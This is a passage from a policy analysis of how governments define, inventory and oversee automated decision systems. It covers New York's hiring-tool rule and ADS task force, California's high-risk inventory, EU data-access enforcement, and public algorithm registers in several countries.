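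The weight test is weaker than it looks because it compares the software with the next most important criterion instead of measuring the software's overall influence on the decision. A tool that counts for 30% of a decision is covered if seven other criteria count for 10% each. In Schwarz's example, two tools that count for 50% each both fall outside the rule, even though software determines the entire result.

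Stated weights can also mislead. An employer might add 40% of a software score to 60% of an experience score, both out of 100. If applicants' software scores range from 20 to 90 and their experience scores from 50 to 60, the software score can separate two applicants by 28 points, but experience can separate them by only 6. The software score then largely determines the ranking, even though its stated weight is smaller. The rule does not specify whether "weight" means the stated percentage or the actual effect on the ranking.

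The Manhattan company might still be wrong to think it is exempt. If the recruiter works down the ranking and stops after 60 files, the other 140 applicants were rejected on their rank alone. For them, the company seems to have relied "solely" on the software, which meets the first test. A log of which files the recruiter opened would settle the question, but the rule doesn't require the company to check one before deciding that the law doesn't apply.

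### The task force and the spreadsheet

New York had already tried a broad definition for its own agencies. Local Law 49 of 2018 defined an automated decision system (ADS) as "computerized implementations of algorithms" used "to make or assist in making decisions". The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019), which the law created, noticed at its first meetings that this could include a spreadsheet, since an employee who adds up figures with a formula and looks at the total is arguably using an ADS.

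Some members wanted to keep the broad wording because any limit might exclude a system that deserved attention. Others thought the broad wording would distract the city from the systems the law was meant for and make the recommendations impossible to carry out. The group considered alternatives for many months, and several members argued for specific ones, but it agreed on none. The group had reviewed only four examples of systems in use, which made agreement harder.

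The task force proposed sorting systems by priority instead. Its criteria included how complex a system is, how easily someone can explain it, how it uses personal information, and how it can affect a person's liberty or finances. This is a reasonable answer to the spreadsheet problem because the sum in the spreadsheet would have low priority and few duties, unlike a model that predicts harm to children.

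But the task force did not decide how to score the criteria or where to draw the lines between priority levels. It concluded that these decisions needed more time and might vary by agency. Agencies were to identify their own highest-priority tools under guidelines that a future office would write, which in effect left that office to settle the members' disagreement.

### Who applies the definition

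California's case suggests that even a well-chosen definition can fail if the wrong people apply it. A 2023 law, AB 302, required the state's technology department to compile a comprehensive inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose. The California Department of Technology's *High Risk Automated Decision Systems ADS Report 2025* (2025) also lists a requirement to describe the personal information each system uses. According to CalMatters' *State claims there’s zero high-risk AI in California government*, a system is high-risk if it can assist or replace human decision makers in areas such as criminal justice, education, employment and health care. This definition depends on what a system does and the field it is used in. As CalMatters describes it, the definition doesn't consider how much weight the system's output carries relative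 to other factors in a decision.

The department surveyed nearly 200 state bodies and reported in 2025 that none of them used a high-risk system. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told the news outlet that the department had only reported what agencies told it. A commentary in CalMatters (2026) says its writers requested the underlying data and received one spreadsheet, with a column headed "Is ADS used" and the word "no" for every agency.

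Public documents already showed that the answer was wrong. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the corrections department had been using COMPAS, software that estimates whether an inmate will reoffend, for at least a decade. The state employment department's fraud detection system had paused benefits for 600,000 people in the last week of 2020. In June 2026 the state acknowledged six high-risk systems, including COMPAS. Others screen unemployment claims for fraud or check whether students wrote their work with AI, according to HSJ Chronicle's *California Acknowledges Using High-Risk AI Tools*.

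Agencies had used some of the six systems for years, so new purchases cannot fully explain the rise from zero. More likely, agencies gave different answers to much the same question after the department interviewed a few of them. The count is still incomplete because the law exempts the courts and the University of California, as LAist notes.

It is not clear why so many agencies answered no. Some may have wanted to avoid attention, and some may have filled in the form without asking anyone. Others may have believed that a score their staff can ignore doesn't "assist" a decision.

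Evidence from Seattle suggests that sincere mistakes happen. Young, Katell and Krafft (2019), in *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*, examined the city's 2017 surveillance ordinance and surveyed similar efforts in five other cities. The ordinance gives the public a say before the city acquires surveillance technology, and the ACLU of Washington (2017) described it as covering equipment, hardware and software. Many of these technologies contain algorithms. A camera that reads number plates, for example, needs one to recognise the characters.

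The researchers found notable cases where city employees did not recognise that a technology covered by the ordinance used algorithms or machine learning. They called this a definitional gap and warned that it could hinder future laws on algorithms. The study is mainly about one city and a law with a different purpose, so it cannot show how common the mistake is. But the employees had little obvious reason to hide an algorithm in a technology they were already disclosing, so ignorance is the more plausible explanation.

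Young and colleagues recommended that laws distinguish more finely between types of system, and that officials use risk assessment tools when implementing the laws. Plainer questions would probably help too, because an official who doesn't know whether the office uses an "automated decision system" may well know whether any of its software gives people a score, a flag or a place in a queue.

Under both New York's hiring law and California's inventory, the user of a system decides whether it is covered, and must do the work that follows if it is. *Auditing Work* adds that job applicants in New York have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its tool is exempt. Lawmakers could give the first decision to the seller, as the 2020 bill did, or to a central office. They could also leave it with the user but require written reasons for deciding that a system is not covered, which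 would at least give an inspector something to check.

### Testing the case for a narrow definition

Supporters of narrow definitions are right that broad wording can cover even a spreadsheet and waste people's time. Drafters can avoid this by excluding trivial tools, or by applying duties only to systems with serious effects, as the task force proposed. The three tests in New York's hiring rule don't depend on how trivial a tool is, so they can exempt a ranker that helps sort thousands of applicants and cover a crude quiz that a shop uses to choose one assistant.

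The same is true of the cost to small employers. A firm that hires two people a year may struggle to pay for an annual audit, and wanting to spare it is reasonable. But the rule doesn't distinguish firms by size. A five-person firm that relies entirely on a score needs an audit, while a bank that gives the same score equal weight with an interview does not. An exemption for small firms would target the problem better, and the pooled audits that the rule already allows also reduce the cost.

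Large employers also complained about the burden of complying. In comments on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), the hospital system NYU Langone Health reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year, or about 29 for each. It feared that giving ten business days' notice would delay urgent hiring. This objection concerns the notice requirement, and a standing notice on the hospital's careers page would seem to meet most of it. Narrowing the definition of covered tools would also remove the delay, but the law would then no longer require audits of the excluded tools.

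Vagueness is a more serious concern, because an employer that cannot tell whether a law applies may ignore it or overspend on lawyers. Seyfarth (2022), a law firm that advises employers, told the department that clear coverage is key to compliance. But the narrow definition did not make coverage clear. SHRM complained that the revised version still left employers unsure what it covered, and auditors interviewed after the rule took effect called its scope "too open for interpretation". A rule that covered all software that scores or ranks individual applicants would be broader than New York's and easier to apply, because coverage would not depend on what a recruiter was thinking.

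The best argument for a narrow definition is probably the oversight body's limited capacity. An office with a handful of staff cannot read thousands of filings, and it may miss a dangerous system among the trivial ones. This justifies limiting which systems need a full audit, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the rest entirely unrecorded. A one-line entry takes little effort to file and would let the office discover later if it had set the limit in the wrong place.

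### Signs that a definition is failing

The clearest warning sign is a short list of declared systems in a field where many are known to be in use. To spot this, investigators need a source independent of the people making the declarations, such as purchase records, vendors' customer lists, budget reports or old press releases. In California, journalists needed only what two departments had already disclosed elsewhere. In New York, researchers found few posted audits in a city with thousands of employers, although nobody knows how many of them use covered tools.

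Another bad sign is when similar users of the same product disagree about whether the law covers them. One employer may post an audit of a ranker while a competitor with the same ranker and a similar hiring process posts nothing. Either could be right under a test based on human involvement, but if this happens often, coverage probably depends on how each company's lawyers describe its recruiters' role.

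Vendors' language can change before the numbers do. A vendor might rename its "score" an "insight", or add a sentence to its contracts stating that the recruiter always makes the final decision. If the recruiter still sees the same screen, the vendor has changed its description to fit the law without changing the software.

Auditors may notice problems with the law's scope before the regulator does, because employers ask them for advice. One auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* described a "first hurdle" with clients, who wanted to know whether complying was a good use of resources. A regulator could ask audit firms each year how many enquiries ended with the client deciding it was exempt, and which of the three tests the client relied on.

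## Getting information out of agencies and vendors

After an oversight body decides which systems a law covers, it still has to find out how they work, and the people who run them may not want to tell it. New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force, which ran from May 2018 to November 2019, spent much of that time asking for this information. The City Council had first considered a law that would have made such requests unnecessary.

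### From published code to a study group

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the Council's technology committee, introduced a 71-word bill covering agencies that use algorithms to target services, impose penalties or police people. According to Kagan's *A Case for Clarity In the Age of Algorithmic Injustice*, the bill would have given these agencies four months to publish their source code, the instructions that programmers write. It would also have required them to let members of the public enter data and see the result. Vacca had heard that a computer decided who got an apartment in public housing, and he asked "On what basis?" at a hearing that October.

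Most members of the public who spoke at the hearing supported the bill. City officials doubted that agencies could carry it out, and feared that people would attack or "game" the systems once they understood them. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) records these objections. Researchers and civil rights groups wrote this "shadow report" as an alternative to the task force's official one. Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies, called the bill "unworkable" because it could expose confidential and proprietary information, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *New York City commits to open data and open code* (2017).

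The worry about gaming is reasonable for some systems. Someone who could query a fraud detector without limit might find the largest false claim it would let through. The worry is much weaker for software that assigns apartments. Published code would also have helped fewer people than the bill's supporters may have hoped. Kagan notes that when a judge released the code of a DNA analysis program used in criminal cases, it took a graduate student's 60-page review to convey what the code meant. The testing clause might have been more useful, since a public defender could have altered one fact about a client and seen whether the score changed.

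Over the next two months the Council considered a compromise that would have required the mayor to publish a list of all the automated decision systems that agencies use, with the purpose of each. He would also have had to publish either a plan for releasing technical information or a detailed explanation of why the city could not. This draft met most of the objections, because a list of names and purposes reveals no code. But on 7 December the committee removed every disclosure requirement and kept only a task force to study the subject. The Council passed that version 47 to 0, and it became Local Law 49 in January 2018 without Mayor de Blasio's signature.

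Greyerbiehl (2020), in *Automated Decision Systems Task Force*, says the source code requirement was dropped because the administration was concerned that publication would violate contracts with vendors. That concern doesn't explain why the list was also dropped.

New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017) called for the task force to recommend, among other things, how the public could "meaningfully assess" each system, but it gave members no right to see any of the systems. It let the mayor appoint the members and the chair, and the chair could keep members out of meetings that might involve proprietary information. The law required no disclosure that would reveal such information, interfere with a police investigation or compromise public safety.

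### Eighteen months of asking

The task force had 17 members and three co-chairs, all unpaid. The co-chairs were city officials, and the members included academics, civil rights advocates, agency lawyers and the executive director of Tech:NYC.

Members from outside government wanted to examine systems the city was actually using. The group began to develop "ADS Cards", a form on which the people who build or run a system would give specific details about it. At the start of 2019, the city had the group abandon the cards. Two members, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and the technology researcher Solon Barocas, said the reasons "remain unclear" and took their complaint to the Council that April.

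*Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (2019) reports that the city had not identified a single system despite numerous requests. The day before the hearing, the city suggested for the first time that it might provide two examples, but it gave no date. It had cited privacy and security concerns. Stoyanovich and Barocas accepted that these could justify some secrecy, but argued that the task force could not weigh them without basic details of the systems and the specific risks.

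The co-chairs admitted under questioning that the task force had not reviewed any of the city's systems. The chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, testified that the city did not plan to produce a list of them for the task force or the public. Instead, the co-chairs intended to develop criteria for what counts as an automated decision system.

A week after the hearing, the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, published its own chart of systems that the city was known to use, compiled from news reports and public documents. The city comptroller had also sent the task force questions in March about eight types of system. Many systems were therefore already known, and a list that only named them would have revealed little.

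The dispute came up again on 30 April, at the task force's first public forum. When someone asked whether the final report would discuss any real city systems, members from outside government described their trouble getting information. The public comment period ended half an hour early, and the shadow report says the chairs gave no explanation.

The task force eventually saw four examples, from the transport, police, education and fire departments, after the city had worked out a procedure for legal review. The co-chairs had told the Council on 4 April that there had been none, so the task force must have seen all four in the last seven and a half months.

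### The report of November 2019

The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force recommended a central office to guide agencies, more public education, and a system for agencies to report on their most important tools. But it said agencies should report only "when possible given relevant legal and security considerations", and the city should publish the reports only after a further legal and security review. An agency that had withheld information from the task force could therefore withhold it from the new office on the same grounds. Some members wanted the office to have enforcement powers, but others disagreed, and the report did not recommend any.

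City Hall spokeswoman Laura Feyer defended the result, telling MuckRock that the group had reviewed examples in four fields and reached "an overwhelming consensus" on its main recommendations (*With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*). According to the official report, some members had doubted whether the city could tell which tools met such a broad definition or legally share examples.

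The text of the law also supported the city. Local Law 49 called for recommendations and did not mention an inventory, because the Council had deleted that requirement from the bill. The shadow report responds that no official ever said a list was outside the task force's remit. Both points seem right. The law neither required nor prohibited a list, which left the choice to the administration under review.

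Meredith Whittaker, a task force member who co-founded AI Now, told WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019) that the report "could have been written without a task force convened". Albert Fox Cahn, who had attended in place of a member, was harsher in an essay on the website of S.T.O.P., the privacy group he later founded. He described delays and then "outright denials", and alleged that the city held model cards for dozens of systems, setting out each system's intended use, training data and performance.

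In Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn*, a city spokesman responded that Cahn had represented his employer at only three of several dozen meetings and other sessions, and had misunderstood the task force's legal mandate. Cahn had stopped attending in January 2019, so his account of that spring is second-hand, but it matches what sitting members told the Council. His claim about the model cards has no such support. That claim matters because the task force needed the power to demand the cards if they existed, but the city would first have had to write them if they didn't.

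The shadow report came out on 4 December, endorsed by more than 20 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union. It says agencies gave the task force selective information about one system, whereas the official report counts four. Its contributors wrote it before the official report appeared, which may explain the difference. The shadow report recommends that any similar body in future have the authority to obtain information about all existing systems, without special exemptions, and to choose a representative sample to study.

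### Four kinds of refusal

The city often raised several objections at once, which made them hard to answer. An agency that declines to hand over a document may have no duty to provide it, may have promised a vendor secrecy, may fear for someone's privacy or safety, or may not have the document. A remedy for one of these problems can be useless for the others.

The task force's most basic problem was that it had no legal power to compel anyone. An advisory group can manage without this power as long as the mayor wants it to succeed. If he doesn't, it needs a statute that requires agencies to answer and lets the group sue if they won't. Stoyanovich and Barocas asked the Council to amend the law in this way if the city kept refusing. The Council could also have helped directly, since its investigations committee can subpoena documents.

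The city can best deal with trade secrets before it buys the software. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* points out that public records laws do not directly apply to the private companies that supply governments with AI. If an agency never obtained a vendor's test results, a request to the agency won't produce them. The shadow report therefore recommended that every contract require documentation of the data behind a system, its performance, and any tests for bias. Rashida Richardson, its editor, said in the Nextgov article that New York should use its purchasing power and refuse to hire companies that would not disclose such details. A small town has less leverage and might lose the only suitable supplier if it insisted on disclosure.

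A state can help by changing the rule for every buyer at once. In 2019, Idaho barred vendors from claiming trade secrecy for software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. AI Now Institute's *New York City Automated Decision System Task Force Comments Compilation* (2019) cites this law as a model.

Trade secrecy is also a weaker reason to withhold information from an oversight body than from the public. A vendor can reasonably fear that publication will let a competitor copy its product, but that risk is smaller with an oversight body that doesn't compete with the vendor and whose members have signed a confidentiality agreement. Local Law 49 applied the same exemption to both kinds of disclosure.

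Privacy and security plainly justify withholding some records, such as the case files behind a child welfare model or details that would help someone break into a city network. But an agency can usually disclose a system's purpose, the types of data it uses and how often it is wrong without identifying anyone. The agency should have to justify each item it withholds, and someone outside the agency should decide whether the reason is good enough. Members of the oversight body could read the most sensitive records on the agency's premises, or with the names removed.

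An agency can't hand over records that nobody kept, even if the law compels it to. It may have bought a system without writing down what the system was supposed to achieve, or never have checked the predictions against what happened. The law therefore has to require agencies to create records before they start using a system, and to keep them. The task force found even keeping records difficult, because a system's software, data and results change over time. It left open which parts to archive, for how long and at what cost. A modest rule could start by requiring agencies to keep the contract, the stated purpose, the test results and a dated note of each major change.

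An agency may be vague about which of these problems it has, so it helps to answer any refusal by asking whether the document exists, who holds it, and which rule prevents its release. If an official can't answer the first question, the agency's records probably have a gap.

### What public records requests bring back

People outside government can also request documents under freedom of information laws. The best-known test of how well this works for algorithms is Brauneis and Goodman's *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018). They filed 42 requests in 23 states to see how much they could learn about six predictive programs used by state and local governments.

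Most governments did not disclose enough for anyone to evaluate whether the predictions were accurate or fair, according to MIPLC's *Algorithmic Transparency for Governments*, a summary from a Munich law centre where Brauneis presented the study. Brauneis and Goodman concluded that governments must record what they want an algorithm to do and how well it does it, vendors must tell the agency enough about how they developed the algorithm, and agencies and courts must treat trade secrecy as the limited exception that the law intends. The first two changes concern what an agency knows, so being more willing to disclose would not be enough.

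The study covers the late 2010s, when few governments had rules on documenting algorithms, and its six programs were not a random sample of government software. Later experience has not been much better, though the evidence for this comes from individual cases.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, asked the New York police for records about software that predicts where crime will occur. The police refused and then rejected an appeal, so the centre sued. It won a court order a little over a year later, and the police took almost another year to hand over some of the records. Ángel Díaz, the centre's counsel, told the task force in 2019 that the centre still did not fully understand how the system worked. That same year, the AI Now Institute complained that some city agencies answered requests by claiming not to understand the technology they were using.

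NFOIC (2022), a freedom-of-information coalition, found that governments often withhold even the contracts for "smart city" technology, such as networks of cameras and sensors. In New Orleans, the news outlet The Lens received incomplete and inaccurate records. California released a spreadsheet of "no" answers that was no more informative than those records.

Disputes are more likely to be reported than routine successes, so these cases can't show how often requests fail. But they do show that even a persistent requester with lawyers may need two years to get part of an answer, which is longer than the eighteen months the task force had for all its work.

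### A law that can fine those who refuse

The task force could not compel or penalize an agency that refused to provide information. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives researchers access to platforms' data and lets the European Commission penalize companies that obstruct that access.

The Act gives researchers two kinds of access to platform data. They can study data that are already public, such as posts and the reactions to them. Those who pass a vetting process can also obtain certain non-public data to study risks to society. The detailed rules for the second kind took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

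On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Act (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). Only part of the case concerned researchers' access to public data. The Commission also found X's paid "blue checkmark" deceptive and objected to the poor state of the public advertisement archive that the Act requires.

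When the European Commission fined X, it gave the company 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing its data access and advertising archive, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. A European board then had a month to comment on the plan, and the Commission had another month to decide. If X failed to comply, the Commission could impose further payments at regular intervals. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the plan's approval on 16 July 2026, a little over seven months after the fine.

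In autumn 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also breached their transparency duties. According to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, a final decision against them could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Preliminary findings carry no penalty, and the companies could examine the evidence, reply and offer remedies.

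Even with these powers, the Commission had obtained only an approved plan from X by July 2026, which does not itself give researchers data. Penalties also attract political opposition. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes how the Republican-led judiciary committee of the US House of Representatives published the Commission's decision in January 2026 and presented it as evidence of censorship. Still, X had to commit to specific measures by a fixed date, whereas New York's task force got only a suggestion that it might receive two examples at some unspecified time.

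A city can't simply copy the fines, because fining its own police department just moves money from one public account to another. A more credible threat is to bar an agency from buying, renewing or expanding a system until it has handed over the records. Suspending a system already in use is harsher and could hurt the public if staff have come to depend on it.

### Clauses for a drafter

The law that creates an oversight body should settle at least six matters. The time limits below are examples that a drafter would have to adjust to the size of the government.

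1. Power to compel. An agency must provide any record about a covered system that it holds or has a right to obtain from a vendor. Without the second half, an agency could leave awkward documents with the vendor. The body should be able to go to court without the mayor's permission, and the police should not have a general exemption.

2. Record-keeping. Before using a system, an agency must write down its purpose, the data behind it, the results of tests, and the name of the official responsible.

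3. Deadline. The agency has 10 working days to say which of the requested records exist and who holds them, and 30 to deliver them. It may have one extension if it gives written reasons.

4. Confidentiality terms. Members may read trade secrets and personal data but may not publish them. They must remain free to publish their conclusions. Otherwise a member could learn that a system was badly flawed and be unable to warn anyone.

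5. Contract conditions. Every new or renewed contract must oblige the vendor to supply documentation, permit independent testing, and waive trade secrecy claims against the oversight body. Older contracts will escape this clause until they come up for renewal, so the body should ask for a list of renewal dates.

6. Consequence of refusal. A missed deadline leads automatically to a public notice naming the agency, then to a freeze on new spending on the system, and then to a court order. If each step needs a fresh political decision, the body is back to relying on goodwill.

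The body can test these clauses early by trying to obtain full records on one named system within 60 days. It might choose the model that New York's child welfare agency uses to rank investigations, and ask for the contract or development plan, the latest accuracy and bias tests, the instructions to staff, and a history of changes. The body should choose the system itself, because an agency would offer its best-documented one. A system that involves both an outside vendor and sensitive data is a harder test than a traffic model built in-house.

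The body should record why each missing item wasn't provided. If the vendor has the test results but won't share them, the contract needs changing, and if nobody ran the tests, the agency has to start testing. Complete records for one system don't guarantee complete records for the rest, so it would be worth repeating the request for a system chosen at random.

If the task force had tried this when it began meeting in the summer of 2018, it would probably have known by that autumn that it could not get what it needed. It would then have had about a year to persuade the Council to change the law. Stoyanovich and Barocas made that request seven months before the report was due.

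## Keeping a public register of systems complete and useful

An algorithm register is a published list of the automated systems that a government uses. New York's task force spent eighteen months asking which systems existed, which a good register would have made unnecessary. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020, and by 2024 an international survey had counted 69 active ones, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026). Residents can use a register to find out which software affects them, oversight bodies to choose what to inspect, and officials to see what other departments have already bought.

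The designers of a register have to decide who fills in the entries. The agency that uses a system knows it best but has the most reason to leave it out, so someone else has to look for omissions. The designers also choose the fields, and agencies rarely volunteer information that the fields don't cover. A yearly list takes little work to produce, but a tool that an agency adopts in January can stay unlisted for more than a year. If each edition replaces the last, readers lose track of systems that changed or disappeared.

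### New York's yearly list

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 35 of 2022* (2022) requires a yearly list of agencies' algorithmic tools. The city's technology office collects the agencies' entries and checks that each tool uses machine learning, predictive analytics or a similar method to make or assist decisions that materially affect the public.

| Year covered | Tools listed | Agencies listing at least one |
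|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 11 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 |
| 2024 | 55 | 13 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 |

More agencies listed tools, and the average number each listed rose from 2.8 to 4.5. Part of the increase comes from new use. At least ten of the 2025 entries give a first-use date in that year, including Microsoft Copilot in several offices and a feature that suggests complaint categories from a resident's photo.

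Part of the rise in the yearly count comes from better reporting. The city comptroller's office joined the list for 2025 and reported Google Translate, which it had used since January 2014. That raised the count by one without any change in what the government did. The technology office had also been recruiting more participants. Its representative told the Council in October 2024 that it had worked with 45 agencies the year before and had just invited 24 more offices, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024), a transcript of the hearing. The yearly totals combine better reporting with new use of tools, but anyone with all four editions could separate the two by counting the tools that first appear well after their first-use date.

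The list is probably still far from complete. Of the 58 agencies that took part for 2025, 39 reported no tools at all, including the Department of Finance, the Department of Probation and the Housing Authority. Some of them may have none. But two offices listed Zoom's automatic captions for public events, and a third listed Webex's transcription feature. If captions count, at least one of the 39 agencies has probably used them too. Lipsky's work on front-line discretion predicts such differences between offices filling in the same form. The Council was invited in 2024 but is not among the 58.

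City officials describe the record more favourably. Alex Foard of the technology office told the same hearing that agencies had shown "100% compliance for all 4 years", according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology* (2024). That figure seems to measure whether agencies responded, so an agency that wrongly answered "none" would still count as compliant. Council Member Gutiérrez asked why the reports no longer showed how many tools agencies had identified as well as how many they had reported. Foard attributed the change to the switch from an earlier executive order to Local Law 35. Comparing the two numbers had given outsiders a rough idea of how many tools agencies considered but left out.

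The three tests also exclude some software that matters more than captions. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation gives the example of an online benefits form that applies eligibility criteria from state law. Agencies do not have to list it, because applying fixed criteria does not count as data analysis. Yet a mistake in coding those criteria could wrongly turn away thousands of people.

### One entry, read closely

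The entry for the child welfare agency's model, which ranks open investigations for extra review, is one of the fuller ones. According to the entry, the agency built the model without a vendor and has used it since May 2018. On day 10 of an investigation, the model estimates how likely each child is to be the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months. Each investigation gets the highest score of any child in it. The agency trained the model on about 815,000 observations from closed cases and tested it on another 205,000. Neither the reviewers nor the caseworkers see the scores.

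The same reader cannot find out how often the model is wrong. The agency presumably has an accuracy figure, since it tested the model, but none of the form's 18 items covers accuracy. The form also has no place for error rates by race, the cost, the name of a responsible official, or how a family could object. The missing error rates matter because the model's inputs include a family's earlier contact with the agency. If caseworkers used to investigate some neighbourhoods more readily than others, families there might get higher scores for that reason alone. The entry also leaves out whether the 3,000 or so reviews each year have protected any children.

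Other entries give less information. The police department has used facial recognition since October 2011, but under "Frequency of Use" it wrote "Not specified", as it did for its two other tools. The technology office had added that field in response to residents' comments at four sessions in Queens libraries. The entry for the MyCity chatbot records that the city shut it down in February 2026 but gives no reason.

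### What the police published

The POST Act, the city's 2020 law on police surveillance, requires more of the police than Local Law 35 does. The department must post a draft policy at least 90 days before it uses any new surveillance technology, and the public then has 45 days to comment. The city's Department of Investigation, a separate agency that investigates misconduct in city government, must also audit the policies every year.

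The NYPD posted 36 policies in April 2021. The NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD’s Response to the POST Act* (2022) found that they largely met the letter of the law but were too general to audit. Many used the same stock wording on who could see the data and how long the police would keep it. If a policy doesn't name the outside agencies that may receive data, an auditor can't establish that the police shared data with the wrong one.

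The police had also grouped related technologies under single policies. They argued that the tools worked similarly and that the Act did not require an inventory of every one. The investigators objected that the police could then add a new device to an existing group and start using it without notice or public comment. The Act's wording left another gap because it required the police to report any unequal effects of the *policy* on protected groups, rather than the effects of the technology. Only five of the 36 policies also discussed the technology itself.

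In 2023 the police introduced five more technologies without writing a new policy for any of them. They treated Digidog, a remotely operated robot, as covered by their policy on "situational awareness cameras". The NYC Department of Investigation concluded in *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024) that Digidog needed its own policy. It accepted that the other four technologies, including a patrol robot and a fingerprint-scanning phone app, needed only additions to existing policies, but found those policies incomplete. The notice procedure worked at least once. City & State (2024) reported that the police published a new draft policy, with a comment period, when the mayor announced gun scanners for the subway.

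A detailed policy can also be wrong. According to the police department's drone policy, one technical unit operated and supervised every flight. The NYC Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2024) found that several other units had been flying their own drones. The policy also omitted fully autonomous flight, three-dimensional mapping and an attachment for breaking windows. The police provided deployment records only for the Transit Bureau, so the investigators could not tell whether drone flights followed the policy. This was the second of three reviews in which they could not determine whether the police followed their own rules.

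The NYC Department of Investigation reported that the police accepted 21 of the 24 recommendations the inspector general made in 2024, but they were not obliged to carry them out. In April 2025 the City Council made many of the recommendations binding through three amendments. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 54 of 2025* (2025) requires regular reports on newly acquired technologies to the Department of Investigation, which can now also request an itemised list of everything the police use. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 55 of 2025* (2025) requires counts of facial recognition searches, including those for misdemeanours. The third amendment, as summarised by the New York City Council, requires the police to name every outside body that receives surveillance data and to keep a record of data sharing between governments.

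The text on intro.nyc also requires a policy for any "new and distinct" technology, defines when technologies count as distinct, and extends the section on unequal effects to the technology itself. Together, the amendments turned at least eight of the 15 recommendations from 2022 into legal duties. This took nearly five years from the original Act, but the Council would have had much less to work from without the yearly reviews.

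### Registers in other governments

The US federal government publishes an inventory of its AI uses, and each edition replaces the one before. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) traced individual systems through the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions. They matched entries by identical titles or numbers, then by similarity, and a researcher reviewed the likely pairs. The inventory grew from 710 entries to 3,611 over the three editions. But systems have no permanent identifying number, and the researchers could match only 1,332 entries between the last two editions.

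Agencies left fewer required answers blank in 2025, but the form had also shrunk, from 62 fields in 2024 to 36 in 2025. One of the dropped questions was whether a system could act without direct human involvement.

An agency's own classification of a system also determined how much the agency had to disclose. In 2025, questions about monitoring and appeals applied only to deployed systems that the agency called "high-impact". Of 272 matched systems that agencies had said affected rights or safety in 2024, 44 were outside the high-impact category a year later. Agencies moved 28 of the 44 straight to "not high-impact", which required no explanation, and gave no explanation for 18.

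Some information disappeared from the inventory between one year and the next. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs named race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status as features of its Care Assessment Needs Score. In 2025 it left those answers blank, and nothing indicated that the system had changed. The department accounted for 84% of the answers that disappeared on four questions that agencies had to answer in both years. It completed many of its risk-management answers after an April 2026 deadline, so some blanks in the inventory were answers that came late. But a reader of the combined file could not tell a late answer from one the agency never meant to give.

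Das and colleagues recommend assigning permanent identifiers, logging changes to the questions, keeping old answers visible, giving a reason for every reclassification, and labeling different kinds of blank answers separately. These steps would cost little compared with compiling the inventory, and New York could also use them for its list.

Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025. For *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) coded all 409 systems in it, which came from 42 institutions. Of these, 86% were for internal use, mostly to make government work more efficient. Departments may seldom use AI on the public, or they may have been more willing to list harmless office tools than contentious ones, and it is impossible to tell which from the register alone. The entries covered technical capabilities well but largely left out staff training, uncertainty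 in the results, and how officials use their own judgement. The researchers studied only the register's text, so they could not tell whether departments neglected these matters or just didn't write about them.

Germany has no federal register of AI systems, but several platforms publish information about them. Peljto and colleagues turned a 2025 proposal for a national register into a checklist and applied it to two of these platforms, Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten and Plattform Lernende Systeme. They found gaps in several areas, particularly training data and risk assessments. By May 2026, only about two-thirds of the systems on the Marktplatz were in operation, so its total would overstate how much AI the government uses.

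The best data on completeness come from the Netherlands, which has had a national register since December 2022. In a 2024 study that Peljto and colleagues describe, Esther Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Only 5% of entries included an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. The UK made its reporting standard mandatory for central government departments in 2024. Under such a mandate, outsiders at least know which departments to check. When registration is voluntary, they cannot tell whether a missing entry is an oversight or a decision not to register.

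### Do registers change any systems?

Defenders of registers argue that filling in an entry disciplines an agency even if nobody reads it. Nieuwenhuizen's study partly supports them. Registration made Dutch civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks, and she called it a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". But oversight authorities and civil society watchdogs told her the published information was of limited use to them, and officials can reflect on a system without changing it.

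The other common defence is that registers give journalists a starting point. Vital City used the Local Law 35 list as the basis for a November 2026 story about the city's use of AI. In California, however, journalists had to rely on other public documents to show that the state's inventory, which listed no high-risk systems, was wrong.

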